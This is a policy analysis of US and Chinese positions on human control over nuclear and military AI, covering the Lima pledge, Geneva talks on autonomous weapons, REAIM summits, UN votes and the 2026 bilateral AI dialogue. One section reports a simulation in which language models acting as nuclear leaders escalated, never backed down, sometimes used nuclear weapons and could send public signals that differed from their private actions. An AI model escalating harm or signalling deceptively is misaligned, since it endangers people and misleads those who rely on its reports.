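Hardware could protect some of these steps. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, describes proposals to physically separate launch systems from networks that run AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through one-way links with a human operator, and a launch would need two mechanical keys. A one-way link is easier to inspect than a program, but neither military is likely to let the other inspect its command centres.

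### What Washington has promised on its own

The Biden administration had already set a broader rule for the United States in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. "Informing" appears to include warning, assessment and options, while "executing" includes the launch. But the Pentagon can decide which actions are critical, and Sun Chenghao's warning about merely formal approval also applies.

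Congress endorsed a similar principle in the annual defence act that became law in December 2024. The act says AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action to carry out a president's nuclear order. This is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, also said that AI could inform commanders faster but a human must always make the decision.

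In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Lora Saalman of SIPRI (2026) compares official documents with technical journals, news reports and industry sources to find out where AI is entering the three countries' nuclear forces. In the American forces, she finds signs of AI in diagnostics for nuclear command and control, maintenance of the B-52 bomber, and management of the warhead stockpile. The national laboratories also use OpenAI's models. Most of these uses are far from advising a president during an attack, but diagnostics matter because a commander needs to know whether a radar that reports nothing is working or broken.

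The 2022 rule is also less secure than it was. By February 2026, the Trump administration had not published its own nuclear posture review, and Saalman notes that its AI Action Plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation. She thinks Washington's position may be changing, though she gives no evidence that it has abandoned the human in the loop.

### What is known about China's nuclear forces

China says that it will never use nuclear weapons first and that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. In a November 2025 white paper, it described a "lean and effective" force with early warning, secure command and rapid response. It publishes little about how commanders would use that force.

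Much of the detail comes from outside researchers. According to a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in the United States, which Saalman cites, nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission. In a nuclear war, orders would most likely bypass the joint commands and go directly from the commission to the launch units, which would save time. The commission had only two members left by October 2026, so human control over China's nuclear weapons depends on very few people.

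Early warning of an attack is becoming more important as China's nuclear forces grow. Defence Industry Europe reports SIPRI's estimates that China has about 620 warheads and had loaded hundreds of missiles into three northern silo fields by January 2026. Silos do not move, so an enemy can aim at them. The Pentagon believes China is preparing for what the PLA calls "early warning counterstrike", which means launching after its sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. A promise never to strike first gives little protection against a false alarm under this posture, because the officers would believe they were striking second.

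China may be adding AI to the steps this posture depends on. Saalman lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the systems with AI for decision-making and situational awareness. Most of her sources on this are unofficial, so they are better evidence of what Chinese engineers are working on than of how the PLA would handle a real alarm.

Some Chinese scholars think using AI in reconnaissance and early warning could make nuclear war less likely. In 2018 researchers at Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when they could not trust each other's intentions. In 2022 a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could reduce misjudgment by making early warning more reliable. Other Chinese experts fear escalation, arms races and accidental use. Horowitz describes a similar disagreement among Western specialists. The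 disagreement among Chinese experts suggests that Beijing would be slow to accept a ban on AI in warning systems, whatever its position on the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Beijing's wording has also become less specific since Lima. In the November 2025 white paper, Beijing called for human control over "relevant weapon systems", a phrase it had used at the United Nations in 2021. The phrase could cover more weapons than the Lima pledge, but it does not name nuclear ones, and it leaves Beijing to decide which systems are relevant. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift again.

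Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as China's DF-26 missile and the American B-52 bomber, create another gap. The United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. An adversary watching a DF-26 or B-52 prepare to fire could not tell which standard applied.

Both governments therefore endorse human control while adding AI around the people who are supposed to exercise it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both as opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. Saalman finds the United States much more open than China. She proposes starting talks with particular functions, such as diagnostics or surveillance, because both sides have comparable information about them. That seems more practical than another debate over what "human control"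 means.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If AI helps with assessment and options, its behavior under pressure matters. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three commercial language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

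The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and fear of a first strike. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither could see the other's choices for that turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one, and notified only that model.

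No model gave way to its opponent or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Payne also found that the nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance of human leaders to use these weapons, did not stop the models from escalating.

The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to nuclear warning. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a time limit. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline made defeat imminent. An AI adviser that looked cautious in a test without a deadline might give different advice when missiles appeared to be on the way.

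The experiment cannot show what either military's systems would do. The models acted as leaders of invented countries loosely based on Cold War rivals, with no human to overrule them. The experiment had only 21 games across three models and seven scenarios, so a few different results could change the percentages substantially. It also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a US-Chinese crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. These findings are a good reason to test any AI adviser under time pressure before a warning centre uses it, but the Lima pledge does not require such a test.

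### The pledge after Biden

Trump had won the American election less than two weeks before the Lima meeting. Reporters therefore asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that the new administration would carry out the agreement, and he replied, "No, obviously not."

The principle has survived under Trump, but in vaguer language. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, China's readout said "AI must be kept under human control", which Lonergan sees as an echo of the Lima pledge. In November, Bessent described the presidents' understanding in Shenzhen as covering military decisions in general. Both statements are broader than the Lima pledge, but neither mentions nuclear weapons, and violations would be harder to prove.

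A vote at the United Nations was less encouraging. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, which asks governments to keep nuclear command systems solely under human control and not to let AI start a strike by itself. Pravda.Ru reported that all the nuclear-armed states withheld support because they considered the language vague and feared it could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and withholding support could mean either voting against the resolution or abstaining. If the report is right, both Washington and Beijing declined to back a text close to what they had affirmed in Lima. The obvious difference is that the resolution covers command systems as a whole, while the Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

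Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries give up nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, agree to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the 2026 review ended without an agreed text, even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, so it added nothing on human control of nuclear weapons. Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five nuclear powers have discussed AI risks in private as part of the review process.

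The leaders of the United States, China and Russia had another opportunity to address human control over nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The text does not mention AI. The South China Morning Post had reported that the three countries were discussing human control over nuclear decisions on the sidelines of the summit, so they either failed to agree on the wording or chose to leave the subject out.

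The three leaders set no date for the dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the line about nuclear war but told reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric." Anews reports that Bessent spoke of a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, but the declaration contains no plan to negotiate limits.

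The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests modest ways to give the dialogue some content, chiefly an agreement between the United States and China to notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both countries, but they have none with each other. China has resisted new ones, yet it voluntarily warned the United States and others before its submarine missile tests in 2024 and 2026. Advance notice would help any warning system recognise a test, whether a person or a program interpreted the signal, and it would be easy to check.

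### A promise that cost little

An obvious objection to the Lima pledge is that neither government gave anything up. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. Perry World House calls the launch of nuclear weapons by an algorithm "relatively easy to disavow", but adds that governments have still made no formal commitments to renounce it.

Breaking this pledge would gain either military almost nothing. In the game described earlier, T is barely larger than R, so the pledge can hold without inspectors, even if the chance of detection is close to zero. For the same reason, keeping the pledge is weak evidence that either military would give up a form of AI it actually wanted.

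Automated retaliation has had serious supporters, however. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed, the system would pass authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Even that system is usually described as leaving the final decision to a human. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster weapons might leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an automated system based on AI. Automation is easier to rule out before a government comes to fear such a strike, because that fear would make it more tempting.

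Sullivan defended the pledge as a starting point. He saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had argued for such an agreement earlier in 2024. Two years later, in War on the Rocks, they called it a "valuable first step" but warned that much work remained. This defence is persuasive about China, because Beijing had refused similar words in September and accepted them in November. It is less persuasive about American conduct, since Washington already had a stricter rule of its own.

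The pledge could still become more specific. Perry World House argues that although AI changes quickly, militaries adopt new technology slowly enough that an agreement reached now would matter for years. The two governments could promise, for example, that no alarm will reach a leader until people have checked it against a second, independent kind of sensor. They would be giving up more than they did in the Lima pledge, because warning is one of the tasks for which both militaries have the strongest reasons to want AI.

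## International rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

Most weapons that use AI are not nuclear, and Washington and Beijing have made no joint written statement about them as clear as the Lima pledge. They have mostly set out their views separately, in UN talks, at summits and in votes. They have also partly swapped roles. In 2023 the United States was promoting principles for military AI while China held back. By 2025 Washington was voting against UN resolutions that it had supported in milder forms a year earlier, and China did not vote against them.

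### How the Geneva talks ended

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. Members agreed to outlaw blinding lasers in 1995, but they could not agree to ban landmines, so frustrated governments negotiated a separate treaty outside the UN process. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the United States never ratified that treaty but gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile.

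CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In November 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible "instrument", which in diplomacy can mean any agreed text, from a treaty to a set of guidelines. The experts were not to prejudge its form, as Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* notes. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the members had agreed to three years of work without negotiating anything.

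The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, the two delegations removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have given "human control" a practical meaning.

Members then had to decide what to do with the report at a review conference, which they hold every five years. It opened on November 16, 2026. At least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, and Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The wording became weaker through the week:

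| Stage | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The members accepted the last version. The experts now have two years to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had given no clear mandate to negotiate one. Both were right, because the new mandate allows a treaty but lets any member block it.

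Russia did most of the blocking. Antena 3's Romanian report *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* says diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately stalled, while the American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries because each worked to weaken the text. The American delegation was at least open about its aims. It told the conference that, in Shenzhen that same week, Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

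Other countries that make such weapons also had doubts. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. At the start of the week, WGCU had listed France and Germany as supporters of binding rules, so either the reports conflict or the two governments came to accept a non-binding agreement. RBC-Ukraine and another outlet citing the Guardian both list China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

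### What China would ban

China's openness to a protocol means less than it seems, because Beijing defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva experts, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover. In a 2022 paper, it used much the same list to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and described another class it considered acceptable.

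A hypothetical drone shows what the definition covers. A navy launches it over a stretch of sea, where its software searches for warships that match a stored list, chooses one and attacks it without human approval. An operator can recall the drone by radio until it strikes.

| Characteristic | Meaning in China's papers | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill | Yes |
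| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | Arguably not, because an operator can recall it |
| No way to stop it | Nobody can end the mission once it starts | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions and targets | No, it looks for listed warships |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and develops beyond human expectations | No, its software is fixed |

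The drone clearly has only one of the five characteristics. It is therefore not "unacceptable", although no person chose the ship it sinks.

If the enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer recall the drone, so it arguably gains two more of the characteristics. It still falls outside the definition because it attacks only warships and cannot learn. A weapon with all five characteristics would be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and teach itself new ways to kill. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. As with the Lima pledge, Beijing would be giving up little of military value.

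This assumes that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. Requiring only one makes little sense, because lethality is on the list and almost every missile would then be unacceptable. In 2018 Chinese diplomats narrowed the offer further by saying they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, not their development.

China's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, comply with the laws of war and allow people to suspend them at any time. The jammed drone fails the last condition, so it is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. China has asked for a ban only on the unacceptable class, and the 2022 paper does not settle what should happen to the drone. If Beijing turned the condition into a rule, it would matter a great deal, because one of the main reasons to give a drone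 autonomy is to keep it working under jamming.

The United States would not ban the drone either. Its policy, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area and the list of ships. American diplomats have long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy could spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Australia, Britain and Japan, proposed articles that would mainly confirm that autonomous weapons are illegal if no commander could use them lawfully.

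China proposes a new ban, but only on weapons that hardly anyone wants, while the United States prefers to restate existing law. Under either position, a navy could deploy the drone as long as the drone could reliably recognise warships, whether or not its radio link worked.

### Washington's own declaration

In February 2023 the Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles for armed forces. It published a revised version that November with ten measures. Several are fairly practical:

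- Lawyers should review military AI for compliance with international law.
- Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons.
- Developers should test each system for clearly defined uses throughout its life.
- Operators should learn a system's limits, so that they do not trust it too readily.
- Armed forces should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

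These measures address some of the dangers that Horowitz and Sisson describe, such as automation bias and machines that exceed their instructions. An officer could act on the measures more easily than on a general call for human control. But the declaration bans no weapon, leaves each government to judge its own compliance and includes no inspections. The November version also dropped the February version's line about keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions.

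Nearly 60 countries, many of them American allies, had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China had not. Beijing did not help write it and has always said that such rules should come from the UN, where it has a veto in some bodies and many supporters in others. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Jin Liang, in an article for the newspaper Beijing Daily, accused Washington of preferring exclusive "small-circle" rules within its alliances. That fairly describes who signed, though any government could join.

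The declaration's standing under Trump is unclear. His administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn, but it has done little publicly to promote the declaration and has turned away from similar texts elsewhere. American forces could still follow most of the ten measures under the Pentagon's own rules, but Washington can change those rules without consulting any other government.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

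The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse. Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies lists the endorsements in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

| Summit | Text | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
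| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at first, later 45 | No | No |

The Hague text is the most general of the three and the only one both governments accepted. Some news reports say China did not accept it in 2023 either, but they seem to have confused it with the later texts.

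In Seoul, China objected mainly to the passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. The passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, almost exactly the wording of the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review. The pledge Xi accepted in Lima two months later covers only the decision itself. This narrower scope helps explain why he could accept it, though Beijing may also have disliked the Seoul forum.

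But the nuclear passage cannot have been the only obstacle, because the A Coruña text left out any call for human control over nuclear weapons and China still declined to endorse it. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, since two months earlier every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on the UN's resolution about AI in nuclear command.

The 20 principles that remained, agreed in A Coruña, were mild. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Much of this resembled the American declaration of 2023, so it is hard to see which principle Washington could not have accepted.

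Politics probably affected governments' decisions about signing more than the wording did. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign anything, as Victoria Waldersee reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day. By late February 40 had signed, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45.

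Jin explained both refusals more fully. He wrote that Washington feared losing its lead and its freedom to deploy AI, and wanted to keep its policy on autonomous weapons ambiguous. He thought China distrusted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and suspected that the rules would protect countries already ahead. He added that China was catching up quickly and needed "strategic space" to develop and deploy its own military AI. He described the fear that rivals would break their promises as a prisoner's dilemma.

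Jin was not speaking for the government, and his account of American motives is hostile. His account of China's motives is more useful, because Beijing Daily belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee and has little reason to make China look reluctant. In his account, both countries want to keep their military options, although he presents American motives as aggressive and Chinese motives as defensive.

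### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions are not binding, but no single country can veto them. Governments vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The totals below show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | What the resolution sought | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | China |
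|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to all members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In favour | Not opposed |
| 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Not opposed |
| 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 in favour | Pending in November | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

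"Not opposed" means that China did not vote against; the totals do not show whether it voted in favour or abstained. The 2026 figure comes from the Red Cross, which, Anews reports, told the review conference's members to act on the call by 163 states. A vote in favour from Washington would be surprising, given what American diplomats sought in Geneva the following month.

The resolutions became more ambitious each year, going from a request for a report to a call for negotiations. That could explain part of the change in the US position, because a government may welcome discussion but oppose a treaty. It does not explain what happened to a second, milder series of resolutions on military AI in general.

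The United States voted for the general resolution in 2024. In December 2025, after a change of president, it voted against a similar one, which did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly passed it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the other opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. American diplomats said the resolution risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

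The United States did not attend the informal talks in June 2026, which Michael Klare describes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, but largely agreed only that they should keep consulting. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. By not attending, Washington gave up an easy chance to question China about its policy in front of other governments.

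China's abstention on autonomous weapons in 2023 is harder to interpret. China's Foreign Ministry calls the CCW, which meets in Geneva, the most appropriate forum for the subject, so Beijing may have objected to moving part of the discussion to the UN General Assembly in New York. Duplication is a reasonable concern, but keeping the discussion in the CCW also suits China because any member can block a decision there, while a majority in the General Assembly can pass a resolution without China's support.

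### What Beijing has put in writing

China has published more about its principles for military AI than about its practice. In December 2021, it presented a position paper on the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The paper called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, said that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post.

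Later texts have kept the principles but added few details. In October 2025 Shen Jian, Li's successor, listed three to the General Assembly: prudence and responsibility, putting people first, and multilateral decision-making (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*). The arms control white paper of the next month was no more specific, referring to "relevant weapon systems" without naming them. A foreign officer trying to work out what a Chinese drone is allowed to do would still learn more from the 2022 paper, with its narrow definition.

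Chinese diplomats have said openly that China is adding AI to its forces. At A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department said that China would advance "military intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its forces, while refusing to join an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen told the UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI had become an irreversible trend, in the same speech in which he called for human control over weapons.

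An army can adopt AI and still supervise it, so that is not a contradiction. But the promise of transparency is hard to accept without more evidence. None of these texts describes an order to the PLA, a testing standard or a weapon that China decided not to build. Most come from the Foreign Ministry, not the PLA. The American declaration is also only a statement of principle, but outsiders can at least compare it with a published Pentagon directive.

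### Keeping options open, or distrusting the forum?

This record could mean that both governments want to keep their options open and sign only agreements that don't require them to give anything up. It could also mean that both accept the main principles but distrust the forums where other countries want to write them down.

There is good evidence of distrust. China signed the Hague text but not the Seoul one, and it prefers the UN to summits run by American allies. The Trump administration opposes what it sees as global governance, yet the president was willing to discuss human control privately with Xi. American diplomats cited that conversation in Geneva while resisting a treaty. In 2026 the United States also declined to endorse principles that closely resembled its own from 2023, which suggests that content was not its only concern.

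But distrust does not seem to be the whole explanation, because each government offered little even in a forum it liked. China calls the CCW the right place for rules on autonomous weapons, but it proposed a ban there on a weapon that hardly anyone would build. The United States wrote its 2023 declaration itself and included no limit on any weapon. When the Geneva experts considered a concrete rule that a person should check the targets AI selects, American delegates helped to remove it.

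The forum therefore seems to affect which texts the two governments will sign, while their wish to keep military options open limits what those texts can contain. China deserves some credit for being open to a protocol, and will deserve more if it accepts a broader definition. The Geneva experts have until 2028 to find out whether it will. China says people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The experts could ask China to make that condition a binding rule, and ask the United States which part of the rule its forces could not follow.

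## The government AI dialogue, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing also discuss AI directly, without other governments. In the two and a half years to November 2026 they clearly held only one formal session on AI, although two rivals might find it easier to agree when neither has to accept wording drafted by the other's allies. The evidence of what they have agreed about military AI, apart from nuclear weapons, comes mainly from one American official's television interview.

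### One day in Geneva

American and Chinese officials met behind closed doors in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led a delegation from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Neither government named anyone from its armed forces or defence ministry among the participants.

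Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which American officials had already said they would not negotiate. Each side devoted much of its public account to a subject the other did not want to discuss.

In August 2024, after Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the Chinese government said the two countries would hold a second round of talks at an appropriate time. That round had not taken place when Biden left office the following January. The American election probably played a part, as did the mismatch Singer describes between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who wanted the chip controls lifted.

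The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva session with producing the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons six months later. This may overstate the session's role. Beijing rejected similar wording in Seoul four months after Geneva, so the session had not settled the matter.

### AI returns to the agenda

By early 2026, prominent Chinese experts were asking for the talks to resume. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences did so at Davos in January, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. During Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the trip.

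Bessent described a non-military goal for the talks, keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. China's announcement gave no details of the agenda. Before the summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase that could cover almost any topic.

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. On September 3, Xiao still described the Geneva session as the last official dialogue and called the gap of more than two years "remarkable". She added that Washington was shaping much of the discussion because Beijing had published no agenda.

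Relations over AI also worsened that summer. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by training on their output. Bessent, the American official most closely associated with the dialogue, floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, including some whose safety practices the dialogue was supposed to cover. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database then listed a security hole in Anthropic's model Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it.

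### Economic officials take charge

Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic talks with the United States, the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. Bessent focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. The following night, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and said the next meeting was due by November.

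The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should draw on their own strengths and not guard against each other, and that people must keep control of the technology. Trump agreed they should keep talking. But The Straits Times later reported that he had also said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

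The two governments used different names for the talks. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The same article reports that Bessent's ideas for later sessions included AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The governments could discuss both topics without saying anything about their own forces.

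Putting economic officials in charge has an advantage, because Bessent and He meet regularly and have their presidents' confidence. But neither man is responsible for any weapons. Sheehan and Kimmel recommend keeping AI safety separate from export controls, which is harder when the same two men also negotiate over trade.

| Step | Officials named | Defence official named? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | No |
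| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Trump and Bessent; Xi | Unclear |
| Talks before the Washington summit, September 2026 | Bessent; He Lifeng | No |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Trump; Xi, with Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng | None on the Chinese side; US side unclear |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Trump; Xi, with Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming | None on the Chinese side; US side unclear |

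The names of the Chinese participants in the last two meetings come from Xinhua, whose lists end with "and others", so a military officer may have been present. But the four men it named in Shenzhen were responsible for the Communist Party's central office, foreign policy, the economy and Guangdong province. Trump and Xi command their armed forces, so the two people with the most authority over military AI were there. However, none of the four would have had the job of turning what the two leaders agreed into orders and training.

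### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said at a dinner in New York on November 10 that the two countries would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Xie Feng also spoke, but ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports only general remarks from him about cooperation and managing differences, so the US was still setting the agenda.

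A week later the meeting promised by November had still not happened, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves on November 19, but it is unclear whether their officials also held the promised meeting. Xinhua's readout of the summit does not mention one.

Trump, Xi and Bessent described the presidents' conversation in different ways:

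| Source | What the presidents wanted or agreed |
|---|---|
| Xi, in Xinhua's readout, November 19 | The two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump to NBC, November 19 | Some limits on AI, at least minimal ones, would be good |
| Trump to Fox News, after the summit | Both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |
| Bessent to CNBC, November 20 | Humans should be involved in military decisions |
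| Trump at the White House, November 20 | The two countries will set "joint guardrails" |

Only Bessent mentioned military decisions. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that when NBC asked Trump what the minimum would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions. If that is right, they are unlikely to have settled which military actions count as major. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what Trump's "joint guardrails" would look like, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

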